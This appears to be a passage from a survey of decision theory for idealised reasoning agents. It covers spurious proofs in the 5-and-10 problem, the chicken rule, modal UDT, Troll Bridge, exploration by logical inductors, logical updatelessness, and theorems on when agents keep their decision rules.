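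### How this differs from managing the news

EDT's critics object to acting on conditionals that report real correlations, such as the correlation between taking one box and finding the million. They deny that a correlation between an act and an earlier fact is a reason to perform the act.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the act causes the payoff and does not reveal an earlier fact that affects it. EDT and CDT both recommend taking the $10 if they can evaluate that option. If the agent does not take the $10, "if I take $10, I get nothing" is true only because its "if" clause is false. "If I take $10, I get a billion dollars" is true for the same reason, so neither statement describes what would happen if the agent took the $10.

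The two charges also concern opposite errors, since EDT's critics say that it overvalues an act, while the spurious proof leads the agent to undervalue the $10. An agent that chose an option because it wrongly expected a billion dollars would discover the mistake, but an agent that avoids an option because of a false warning never tests the warning. The formal agent's error is therefore a kind of self-confirming pessimism about the option it rejects, even though it arises from an inference that favors whatever one chooses.

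Drescher's inference is closer to EDT, because it treats the act as evidence of how the agent rated its options. But an evidentialist need not make the mistake. If she is certain of the payoffs and only 99.9% sure that she maximises utility, then supposing she takes A6, she should conclude that she doesn't maximise, so she still values A6 at 6. If she is certain of both, A6 has probability zero and its value is undefined.

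She can go wrong if she is unsure of the payoffs and conditions on too little. Suppose one box holds $7, another is equally likely to hold $4 or $8, and people who look inside take the second box only when it holds $8. Among those people, everyone who takes the second box gets $8. An agent who relies on that statistic and takes the second box without looking gets $6 on average. She should have conditioned on taking the box *without looking*, just as Coco should have used the figures for people who give up chocolate for Coco's reason.

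Conditional probability also avoids the problem of conditionals that are true only because their "if" part is false, at least while the agent is unsure what it will do. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it will take $5. The statement "A = 10 → U = 0" is then 99% likely to be true, because it is true whenever the agent takes $5. But the probability that U = 0 *given* that A = 10 is zero, because the agent gets $10 in every case where it takes $10. EDT uses this conditional probability and so takes the $10. Once the agent has proved that it takes $5, however, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so EDT has no estimate that could contradict the spurious proof.

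## Ways to stop an agent's proofs about itself from misleading it

The agent in the 5-and-10 problem goes wrong by proving that it won't take the $10, from which every statement of the form "if I take the $10, then X" follows. One way to prevent this is to keep the agent from ever proving that it won't take an action. In 2011 Vladimir Nesov suggested doing so with the *chicken rule*, under which the agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take.

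### The chicken rule

cousin_it built the rule into a proof-based agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent uses an oracle for provability, like the one described earlier, and follows three steps:

1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves A = a → U = u.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

The first step never takes effect. If PA proved A ≠ 10, the agent would take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. Since PA proves only truths, it doesn't prove A ≠ 10, and for the same reason it doesn't prove A ≠ 5.

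That is enough to solve the 5-and-10 problem. PA proves from the world program alone that taking $5 yields 5 and taking $10 yields 10. If it also proved that taking $10 yields 0, the two conditionals about taking $10 would together imply A ≠ 10, which PA doesn't prove. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs and takes the $10. By the same argument, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

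The rule blocks the derivation from Löb's theorem because a proof of A ≠ 10 would make the agent take the $10. Without the rule, such a proof would make the agent reject the $10, which would make the proof's conclusion true.

An onlooker who assumes that PA proves only truths can work out that the agent takes the $10. The agent can't work this out in PA, which cannot prove its own soundness. This ignorance keeps both actions open to it while it deliberates.

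The agent takes whichever action PA proves to be best, if there is one. But in some problems PA proves no payoff for some action, and then cousin_it's agent gives up at step 2. This often happens in games between players who run different programs or have different payoffs, and cousin_it did not claim to have a good solution for those games.

Benson-Tilsen is dissatisfied with the rule because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule or delete it.

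### Why the search order matters

Benson-Tilsen nevertheless proved that a large class of simple agents needs something equivalent to the chicken rule. These are the agents described earlier, which go through a list of possible payoffs for each action and record the first one they can prove. They can end up taking the $5 if their list for the $10 starts too low.

The remedy is to start every list with an imaginary payoff, ∞, that is higher than any real one. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would record ∞ for that action and would then have to take an action marked ∞. But it records ∞ only for actions it has proved it won't take, so PA would have proved a falsehood, which it doesn't do. The agent therefore never records ∞, and all the payoffs it records are true. Starting each list with the highest payoff that could really occur also works, because any spurious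 proof that survives does no harm.

According to Benson-Tilsen's theorem, no other choice of starting payoffs guarantees that the agent takes the best action whatever the true payoffs are. To see why, suppose that action A has the list that starts lowest, and that it starts below some possible payoff. Another action, B, might really have that payoff. B's list starts at least as high as A's, so the agent will prefer B to A whether it records B's true payoff or the first one on B's list (given a suitable rule for ties). As in the 5-and-10 problem, PA then proves that the agent won't take A, however high A's payoff would be.

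The theorem applies only to agents that know their own search order and compare actions by proof alone. It also requires a world where the payoff depends only on the action and PA can prove each action's payoff. Benson-Tilsen considers the theorem weak evidence that an agent with unlimited powers of deduction may have to limit what it knows about itself. A theory of how to reason without knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs might remove that need.

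### Modal UDT and odd models of arithmetic

*Modal UDT* gets the same protection without a separate chicken rule. It is named after modal logic, in which □ means "it is provable that". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* defines *modal agents* as formulas in this logic that refer to other agents' actions only inside a □. Any match between two such agents has exactly one outcome.

Modal UDT uses the safer search described in the previous section, which looks first for a proof of the best outcome and then for proofs of successively worse ones. *Musings on Exploration* observes that the chicken rule is implicit in this search, because a proof that the agent would not take some action would lead the agent to take it.

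Benja Fallenstein found that this implicit rule gives the agent a strange way of imagining the actions it doesn't take. A *model* of PA is any structure in which PA's axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, but others have extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. Since numbers code proofs, one of these extra elements can count as the code of a proof even though no such proof exists. PA proves a statement exactly when it is true in every model.

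So when modal UDT judges that an action leads to some outcome, it is judging that the outcome occurs in every model where it takes the action. In the standard model of arithmetic, it takes only one action. It takes any other action only in nonstandard models that contain an apparent proof that it won't take that action, because the implicit chicken rule then makes the agent take it.

This does no harm in the 5-and-10 problem, where the payoff doesn't depend on what PA can prove. Fallenstein devised a variant where it does depend on that. With dollar amounts added, the agent can take a safe action that pays $5 or a risky one that pays $10, but the risky action pays nothing if PA proves that the agent won't take it. PA proves no falsehoods, so this exception never applies to an agent that takes the risky action, and an agent that took it without thinking would get $10.

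Modal UDT takes the safe $5, because PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that if the agent takes the risky action, it gets nothing.
2. Suppose also that the agent takes the risky action. Since PA proves that the safe action pays $5, the agent's search must have stopped at $5 or above, so the agent found a proof that the risky action pays $10 or $5.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for the risky action, so it also proves that the agent won't take it.
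4. The exception therefore applies, and the risky action pays nothing.
5. So if PA proves "if the agent takes the risky action, it gets nothing", this statement is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

In Fallenstein's problem, the agent would have received twice as much for the other action. One could object that every agent does badly on some problem, since a designer can choose an agent and write a problem that punishes anyone who acts as that agent does. But the chosen agent could not have escaped by acting differently, because whatever it did, it would have matched itself. The agent in Fallenstein's problem also proves exactly one payoff for each action, so nothing in its proofs indicates an error. A stronger proof system avoids the error, but someone could then write a similar problem for the stronger system.

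### Proof length

In the simplest version of the 5-and-10 problem, genuine conditionals have shorter proofs than spurious ones, so proof length might help tell them apart.

Based on this idea, Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ (where ¬ means "not"), then ψ is what would really have happened if φ had been true. He deliberately left "much shorter" and "really" vague so that a single convincing example could refute the conjecture.

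*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives such an example. Action 2 yields a utility of 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves A = 1 → U = 10, and action 2 otherwise.

PA is consistent, so one would expect action 1 to pay 10. But PA proves that it pays 0. The argument can run like this:

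1. Suppose A = 1.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves A = 1 → U = 10, so PA proves this.
3. PA can confirm that this proof exists and that the agent acts on it, so PA also proves A = 1. It follows that PA proves U = 10.
4. Action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can do that only if it is inconsistent. So PA is inconsistent, and U = 0.

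There is no proof that action 1 yields anything other than 0, so the conjecture implies that the agent would have received nothing for taking it. Worse, the conjecture implies that arithmetic would have been inconsistent if the agent had acted differently.

The same thing happens if the agent considers only proofs up to some length n. The proof that action 1 pays 0 stays short, growing only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that action 1 pays 10, by a proof that traces the agent's computation and shows that it takes action 2. But that proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

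The counterexample's author traces the mistake to line 2 above, which is valid but reasons backwards from the action to the proof that caused it. CDT avoids such reasoning by cutting the causal arrows that lead into the act, but nobody had an equivalent operation for proofs.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to fix the idea by adding what we know about the situation to the supposition. Suppose both that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. A short proof then shows that the agent gets 10. These assumptions contradict each other, so they also imply that it gets 0, but that proof is longer because it has to use Gödel's theorem. Comparing the two lengths gives the intuitive answer. However, Sam Eisenstat found another counterexample, so the revised conjecture also fails.

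Proof length would be an imperfect measure of how people reason about impossible things even without that counterexample. Before Bertrand Russell found his paradox, mathematicians reasoned quite coherently from axioms for set theory that have a short proof of a contradiction. They could do this because they had not noticed the contradiction, but the measure depends on the shortest proof that exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

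### Untaken actions and forced exploration

An agent that uses probabilities doesn't need a proof before it acts. It can take the $10 because it expects the $10 to be worth more. But it still needs some way to learn the value of actions it never takes.

A logical inductor gets its probabilities from a kind of market. Simple programs, called traders, buy and sell shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, so its price serves as the statement's probability. The inductor sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Patterns that a trader could exploit therefore tend to disappear, which improves the probabilities.

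In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers an agent that uses such a market in a long series of 5-and-10 problems. Each time, the agent compares its expected payoff given that it takes $5 with its expected payoff given that it takes $10. It may never learn to take the $10.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes $5 and nothing if it takes $10. The market cancels each bet if the agent doesn't take the action the bet is conditional on. The agent sees the prices and takes the $5. The trader was right about the $5, and its false bet about the $10 is cancelled, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. Other traders may know better, but they don't have enough money to change the price, and they never win any from this trader because the agent never takes the $10.

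This example relies on an unusually rich and perverse trader. A commenter on Garrabrant's post defends considering such worst cases because the behaviour of these markets is hard to analyse precisely. That seems reasonable if one wants a guarantee that the agent will learn.

The obvious remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally. Under *epsilon exploration*, it ignores its expectations in a small fraction ε of rounds and picks an action the market can't predict. When it takes the $10 in one of these rounds, the trader's bet counts and loses money. Garrabrant's agent then learns to take the $10 in nearly all the other rounds.

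Exploration is closely related to the chicken rule. One can extend that rule to any action the agent gives zero probability, and then to any action it gives a probability below ε. Exploring at random has much the same effect, except that the randomness comes from outside the agent's beliefs.

An agent that explores sometimes does things it knows to be bad, which could be disastrous if it makes many important decisions. A subtler problem is that taking an action in order to explore may have different results from taking it because it seems best.

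Suppose the agent keeps the $5 or $10 it takes, and also gets $100 multiplied by the probability that a predictor gives to its taking the $5. The predictor has the same information as the agent and can't tell which rounds are for exploration. An agent that takes the $5 in 99.5% of rounds gets about $104.50 on average, and one that takes the $10 in 99.5% of rounds gets about $10.50. But within any one round, the prediction is the same whether the agent explores the $5 or the $10, so the agent always finds that taking the $10 gets it $5 more. It learns to take the $10 and loses nearly all of the predictor's bonus.

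This is Newcomb's problem again, and exploration has made an evidential agent choose as CDT would. A random act gives no information about how the agent normally decides, so it works like an intervention. Garrabrant expects such an agent to end up defecting in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. The agent's random defections score well because the opponent doesn't predict them, so the agent defects more often, and the opponent then learns to expect defection. Forced exploration gives the agent accurate estimates of what each action causes, but an evidential agent needs to know what outcomes to expect given that it chooses the action.

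An agent could also explore less and less often, so that the loss from exploring shrinks towards zero. *a difficulty with density zero exploration* points out that this may fail if the agent has to wait a long time to learn whether it explored. Normally, exploration should continue because, if it stopped, a trader could profit by betting that the agent wouldn't explore. But if the results come late enough, the trader's debts can grow without limit before any of its bets pay out, so the agent isn't guaranteed to keep exploring.

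### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat also found a problem in which the chicken rule misleads an agent. Abram Demski presents it as a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, for instance because its logic is unsound. Crossing safely is worth 10, the explosion −10, and not crossing 0.

In one version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. A proof-based agent refuses to cross, for much the same reason as in the counterexample about proof length. Refusing is understandable, because the agent can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. Oddly, though, it can prove that the bridge would explode if it crossed.

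The version with probabilities is worse, because the agent should be able to weigh the risk. Suppose that it gives a probability of 1 to everything PA proves. If it gives crossing a probability of zero it crosses, and if it gives staying a probability of zero it stays. These are its chicken rules. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and it stays if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. PA can then reason as follows:

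1. Suppose PA proves that if the agent crosses, it gets −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It was certain that crossing would get it −10 and staying would get it 0, so it didn't cross for the sake of expected utility.
3. It must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if PA proves that crossing gets the agent −10, crossing does get it −10.
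5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing gets the agent −10.

Eisenstat's agent is now certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, so it stays, even if the explosion would cost it only a millionth of a unit. An agent that thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8, and it would cross.

Demski compares Troll Bridge with the smoking lesion. In both cases, an internal fault would incline the agent towards an act and also cause harm, and the agent avoids the act because it would be a sign of the fault. Demski has come to see Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", since the original story is unsatisfactory. The comparison suggests that proof-based agents, like EDT, treat their acts as observations. It also brings back the wishful-thinking objection in a purer form, since the agent gives up 10 to avoid evidence of a fault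 it doesn't have.

One commenter thinks the reasoning against crossing is sane. If a proof-based agent crossed, it would have proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore that it was consistent. Only an inconsistent agent can prove its own consistency, so the agent had better not cross. Demski replies with an example from chess. A player considering a strange move should work out what would follow on the board, rather than reason that she would have to be mad to make the move and would therefore play the rest of the game badly. Otherwise she might reject a good move for seeming mad, even though her avoiding it is the only reason it seems that way.

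This reply is convincing for the version with probabilities. An agent has to work out what a move leads to before it can judge whether the move is mad, but the agent at the bridge makes that judgment first.

Some changes to the agent's program don't solve the problem. If the agent crosses when the options tie, the troll can blow up the bridge for ties too, and the proof still works. Random exploration doesn't help either if the troll counts it as a bad reason to cross. An agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely many times, gaining 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again. An agent that learns only from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs can keep crossing if it starts out expecting crossing to go well.

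The troll is arguably unfair in the version with probabilities, because it responds to the agent's reasons and not only to what the agent does. That objection doesn't apply to the version where the explosion depends only on whether the agent crosses and whether PA is consistent. Demski allows that the problem may be too hard. But dropping the chicken rule without replacing it would make things worse, because the agent would then be open to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls.

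### Searching for both answers at once

In late 2026 transhumanist_atom_understander began looking for a different kind of proof-based agent, for games in which the players can read each other's code. The starting point was FairBot, a modal agent that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other.

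The word "otherwise" is a problem because a real program can't search through infinitely many proofs and then defect. Someone has to choose a proof length at which it stops. FairBot also treats its two actions differently. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so FairBot would always cooperate. PA is consistent, but Fallenstein's example shows that an agent's behaviour in models where strange things seem provable can affect what it actually does.

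In simultaneous proof search, the agent goes through PA's proofs one at a time. It cooperates if it first finds a proof of "I should cooperate" and defects if it first finds a proof of "I should defect". If it finds neither, it runs forever. If PA were inconsistent, the result would depend on the order of the proofs. The designer still has to decide what the two "should" statements mean.

transhumanist_atom_understander, in *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, reported a first attempt on November 28. "I should cooperate" meant "there is a proof that my opponent cooperates". The agent defected if it found a proof of its own cooperation, which resembles the chicken rule. But it could find that proof first only if PA were inconsistent, so in practice it never defected. It either cooperated or ran forever, which was the fault in modal agents that the new design was meant to remove.

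On December 3, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, described an agent that can do both. It uses the same condition for cooperating, but "I should defect" now means "a proof that my opponent defects comes before any proof that I defect". The three agents compare as follows:

| Opponent | FairBot | November agent | December agent |
|---|---|---|---|
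| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always defects | Defects, because no proof of cooperation exists | Runs forever | Defects, on finding a proof that it should |
| A copy of itself | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The results for the December agent depend on a logic that can express which of two proofs comes first. A program that checks statements in a weakened form of this logic settled the first two matches but ran out of time on the third. Anthropic's AI model Claude then found a lemma that, together with Löb's theorem, proves that the agent cooperates with its copy.

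The December agent shows that a proof-based agent can reach both of its actions by finding a proof, without a cut-off or a default. It doesn't yet show how an agent should compare its options, because neither condition refers to payoffs. The agent cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it more. Its designer found the conditions by having a computer try many possibilities and has no rationale for them. To replace the chicken rule, simultaneous search would need conditions that an agent could derive from its payoffs and that also work in the 5-and-10 problem and at the troll's bridge.

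## How much an agent should ignore of what it has worked out

An agent that searches for proofs can learn a digit of pi, what another program will do, or what it will do itself, all without observing anything. UDT has an agent choose its policy using the beliefs it had before its observations, but this doesn't specify whether the agent should also set aside the mathematical facts it has worked out. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) describes thinking longer as a kind of updating, which UDT tries to avoid.

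### Counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi

Counterfactual mugging usually depends on a coin flip, but it can instead depend on whether the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even or odd. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, he gives her $10,000, provided that she would have paid had it been even. Before she works out the digit, she thinks even and odd are equally likely, so if the predictor judges her correctly, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as with the coin.

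The digit is 8. Unlike a coin that landed tails and could have landed heads, this digit could not have been odd, so the $10,000 in her calculation came from an impossible world. Paying on this digit earns no one $10,000 in any possible world, so she can't use one defence of paying in the ordinary case, that the payer cares about what happens in other possible worlds. She would have a better reason to pay if the predictor played the game with many digits. Over 100 digits, half of them odd, a payer would gain about $495,000. But she would have to trust that he doesn't choose digits because they are even.

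It is also unclear what the predictor predicts. The next digit is 5, so he has to work out what the agent would have done had it been even. But if she checks the digit, she will find that it is odd. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* therefore considers the problem undefined. The predictor could alter her program so that her check returns "even", but the same fact may enter her reasoning in several places, and nothing determines which of them he should alter. If he runs her program unaltered and merely tells it that the digit is even, she can exploit him. When he asks for money, she computes the digit. She pays if it is odd, because she must then be in his simulation, and refuses if it is even. She therefore collects on odd digits and never loses $100.

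*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a version of the problem that avoids impossible worlds. The agent can compute a bit b, but the predictor cannot, so he thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely. She takes either $5 or $10. If b is 1, she also gets a large reward, provided that the predictor expects her to take the $5 if b is 0. If the reward is $100, a policy of taking $5 when b is 0 and $10 when b is 1 has an expected value of 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $110 = $57.50, while always taking $10 is worth $10. But once she has computed that b is 0, she gets $5 less by taking the $5 than by taking the $10.

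### A predictor weaker than the agent

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) discusses a less exotic case, known as Agent Simulates Predictor. It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who has much less computing power than the agent but can still learn how she tends to choose. She can calculate exactly what he predicted. If she uses the result, she knows what is in the opaque box, and even under EDT she then takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor expects this and leaves the opaque box empty, so she gets only $1,000. If she couldn't calculate his prediction, she would take only the opaque box under EDT and find $1,000,000 in it.

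The three positions in the debate differ on these cases as follows:

| What the agent ignores | Mugging with a coin | The bit b, when it is 0 | The weaker predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations and computations | Pays | Takes $5 | Takes one box |
| Observations only | Pays | Takes $10 | Takes both |
| Neither | Refuses | Takes $10 | Takes both |

An agent in the bottom row can still get the results in the top row if she binds herself early enough.

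### Ignoring both

The main argument for ignoring both is consistency. Someone who writes a decision program today, while unsure about the digit, should want it to pay later, even if by then it has a proof that the digit is even. A program that updates on the proof will refuse, so before finding the proof it would have reason to rewrite itself. According to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, the program can avoid this only if it has a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it never revises. It would then go on paying even when the answer was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

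In Demski's policy selection, the agent gets this prior by running a logical inductor briefly. It uses the early probabilities to choose a policy, which can then draw on the inductor's later results. The agent pays if the digit was too hard to compute by the time it chose, and it takes one box from the weaker predictor. If it chose earlier, it would pay on easier digits too, but it would also have to take wilder possibilities seriously. Demski calls the method a dirty trick and finds no principled way to decide how early the agent should choose, and so how ignorant its prior should be. One commenter warns that an agent may hand control to beings that don't exist if it ignores too much, and may miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

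Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* raises the same question for two parties who want an AI to serve both their goals. They could agree now on how much weight each goal gets, although mathematical facts they learn later may make those weights look wrong. They could let the AI set the weights once it knows more. Or they could bargain as if they knew even less than they do now, but it is unclear at what point they should stop ignoring what they know.

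The early beliefs are also unreliable. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out that a logical inductor's first probabilities can be almost anything, so its first judgements about policies are close to arbitrary. They want an agent that starts out ignorant but acts on what it learns wherever that is an advantage.

They illustrate this with a biased coin. Every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. If the real toss lands heads, the predictor asks her for $10. If it lands tails, he gives her $100 if she would have paid on heads. In one version, the predictor considers what she would have done after the same practice tosses. Paying is the better policy if the chance of heads is below 10/11. After n heads in a row, the chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so she should pay after eight heads, is indifferent after nine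 and should refuse after ten. In the other version, the predictor averages over what she would have done after each sequence of practice tosses she might have seen, and she should pay whatever she saw. She never updates her prior in either version, but the best policy under that prior depends on the practice tosses exactly when the predictor holds them fixed.

If computations worked in the same way, a bad prior would do less harm. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to arrange this. An hour of thinking changes an agent's beliefs in ways that no list of new facts captures, so it isn't a definite observation like a coin toss. They would treat the agent's whole state of belief as the observation. But an inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences at a time, and a sentence listing all those probabilities is far too long to be one of those sentences. The earlier construction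 in *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* turned out to ignore only which mathematical theory was true, not what the agent had computed.

### Ignoring observations but using computations

A commenter on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) would have an agent ignore her observations but use the results of her computations. The commenter argues that such an agent never has a motive to avoid thinking clearly and can still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that are common in the real world. She would do badly if people often based counterfactual muggings on mathematics, but the commenter doubts that they would.

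The claim about thinking seems too strong. An agent who works out what the weaker predictor predicted loses $999,000 by doing so. Before he made his prediction, she would have paid a lot for a computer too slow to work it out.

One of Soto's two objections is that there is no sharp line between learning a fact by calculation and learning it by observation, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued. Demski's *Policy Selection* includes a case where this matters. A designer builds an agent to plant flowers, and runs it only after predicting that it will plant them. Planting is bad for the agent, but never existing would be worse. The agent should plant if it sets aside the fact that it exists, but not if it takes that fact as given. The designer could supply the fact through the agent's senses or as an axiom. The commenter thinks the line is clear, since an agent with a prior over universes and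 an input channel can count what comes through the channel as observation and everything else it does as calculation. This gives a definite line, but the designer still has to decide what goes through the channel.

Soto also objects that rivals may not accept the same restraint. An agent who uses everything she computes can be exploited by one who committed himself before computing anything. Demski still thinks it worthwhile to be updateless about observations but not about logic, but is uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

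### Ignoring neither

An agent who updates on everything can bind herself while she is still ignorant. She doesn't need to invent a starting point, because she can use the beliefs she has at that time, when both parities still seem possible to her. If she cannot bind herself, she can plan around what she will later do, which philosophers call *sophisticated choice*. She expects to refuse to pay the predictor, so she never makes a plan that she later breaks. But as Wei Dai notes in the discussion of Soto's post, she would still rather have become someone who pays.

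This position gives her the strongest motive to commit before thinking, because she loses a policy worth $4,950 if she computes the digit first. But then she commits based on beliefs she has barely examined, and the problem of poor early beliefs returns.

### Why counterfactuals and updatelessness go together

Demski once hoped to divide the problem into a theory of counterfactuals, which would give the consequences of each act, and a separate theory of which facts to set aside. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski assumed a solution to the problem of counterfactuals and tried to build a substitute for updatelessness from it.

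*CDT=EDT=UDT* (Demski, 2019) argues that the division doesn't work. Its example is the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. A perfect predictor simulates the agent in front of two full boxes, then fills the real agent's large box only if the simulated agent takes the large box alone.

Suppose the agent learns from experience using a logical inductor. It never actually sees a full large box and then takes both boxes, so it becomes certain that it takes only one box whenever it sees the large one full, even if its program would take both. It can also prove what its program returns for that input, but it doesn't connect this proof with what it expects to do. And since it never experiences taking both boxes when the large one is full, it may believe anything about the result.

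The agent ought to conclude that if it took both boxes, it would not really be facing a full large box. It can reach this conclusion by allowing that it may be the simulated agent, in which case the money it sees isn't real. Conditioning on the full box rules this conclusion out, because it treats the full box as certain. The agent's doubt about whether it is simulated changes what it expects from taking both boxes and how far it updates on what it sees. A theory that gives the right counterfactual here therefore also settles part of the question about updating. Demski no longer favours the research direction in that post but stands by most of its observations.

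Computed facts make this harder, because a logical inductor treats what it has computed as certain. It has no natural way to assign probability to being in a simulation where someone has interfered with its calculation of pi.

Uncertainty about one's location does not reproduce everything UDT achieves, either. A commenter imagines a forgetful driver who will pass two identical exits. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second 0, and driving past both 2. If her policy is always to leave, she can be sure she is at the first exit. Driving on just once would take her to the second, where she would leave and get 0. A causal theorist who reasons this way has no reason to change a policy worth 1, although always driving on is worth 2.

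### Games between updateless agents

Soto is mainly concerned with agents who face each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve. Suppose a driver gets 3 for going straight while the other swerves, 2 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and −10 for a crash. A driver who waits to learn the other's plan before choosing is easy to bully, because the other only has to commit to going straight. Each driver would therefore like to commit first.

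Let s be a driver's probability that the other will wait and respond. Committing to go straight has an expected payoff of 3s − 10(1 − s). Waiting has an expected payoff of 2s + (1 − s), assuming both drivers swerve if both wait. Committing is better when s is above 11/12, so two drivers who both start 95% sure that the other will wait both commit, and they crash. More thought might have corrected their beliefs, but a driver who lets her choice depend on what she learns about the other is then a driver who waits. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

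Yudkowsky objects that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees that they can learn whatever they like, but argues that they must decide in advance, using only their priors, whether to let it affect what they do. They can't learn everything first and then choose what to use, because that choice would depend on everything they had learned.

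Another commenter suggests that a driver who meets a committed bully should sometimes go straight anyway. If she does so with probability r, the bully's expected payoff is 3 − 13r. When r is above 1/13, this is less than the 2 he would have got if both had swerved. This deters a bully who foresees it and shares her idea of a fair outcome. Soto replies that the bully may have a different idea of fairness and may punish policies that don't fit it. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to find a way to coordinate. Soto is less confident, because as agents get better at coordinating they also get better at tricking each other, much as a Go player who improves finds it no easier to beat a copy of herself.

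Whether such a race begins also depends on how each agent thinks her choice is related to the other's. If both are fixed programs, what each will do is already a mathematical fact. Their choices are correlated only for someone who has not worked out the answers, and two agents who have not may estimate the correlation differently. Suppose Ann and Bob play the twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. Ann thinks they are 90% likely to choose alike, and Bob thinks they are 50% likely to. Under EDT, Ann cooperates and Bob defects, so he gets $1,001,000 and she gets nothing. Soto doubts that there is an objective correlation they could have agreed on.

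An agent can coordinate with her later selves because they share her original beliefs, but two agents who each set aside what they know may not arrive at the same state of ignorance. This seriously limits how much updatelessness can help different agents cooperate.

### When an updateless agent would keep its decision rule

Meacham's question of whether a decision rule recommends itself also arises for agents that can rewrite their own programs. Demski and colleagues looked for conditions under which updateless agents would keep their decision rule. They say an agent's properties *tile* if the agent has no motive to change them over time. They call their proofs sketches.

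Their simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Under this assumption, an agent that modifies itself to press a button tomorrow does no better than one that presses it tomorrow without self-modification. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good counterpart without self-modification, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Some fairness assumption like this is necessary, because an environment could otherwise give agents a lower payoff just for not modifying themselves.

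The theorem has little bearing on trust, because the agent makes only one choice. Demski and colleagues want an agent that trusts its later choices without knowing what they will be, so they turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses each output separately. A second theorem shows that UDT 1.0 doesn't prefer to modify itself if fairness holds and any policy at least as good as its own overall also looks at least as good when each output is judged separately. This added condition rules out coordination failures like the earlier one in which UDT 1.0 gets $10 when it could have had $20, but it comes close to assuming that the agent's choices deserve trust.

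Their third theorem has the agent reason about its own procedure. It makes five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- Forcing a response is worth the same as pretending to force it when the agent would have given that response anyway.
- The agent expects its own maximising to find a response at least as good as the one in the best pair of responses.
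- The agent is certain that the response that looks best on its own is also the one in the best pair.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, although it need not know what it will do.

Under the assumption about forcing, a self-modification is worth no more than the best pair of responses without one. The agent knows that it will maximise later and expects to do at least as well as that pair, so it has nothing to gain by modifying itself.

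The assumption about maximising is demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorems also measure every change by the agent's own prior, so an agent with a foolish prior could satisfy them and keep deciding foolishly. Extending them to an agent that is unsure of its own computations would require a prior with sensible expectations about what the agent has not yet worked out. Demski and Soto had already built a version of UDT on logical inductors, but it didn't lead to a theorem of this kind. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further constraints on the inductor's beliefs would be enough to get one. For example, an inductor that believes a general statement might also have to believe its instances, including those too long for it to have considered.
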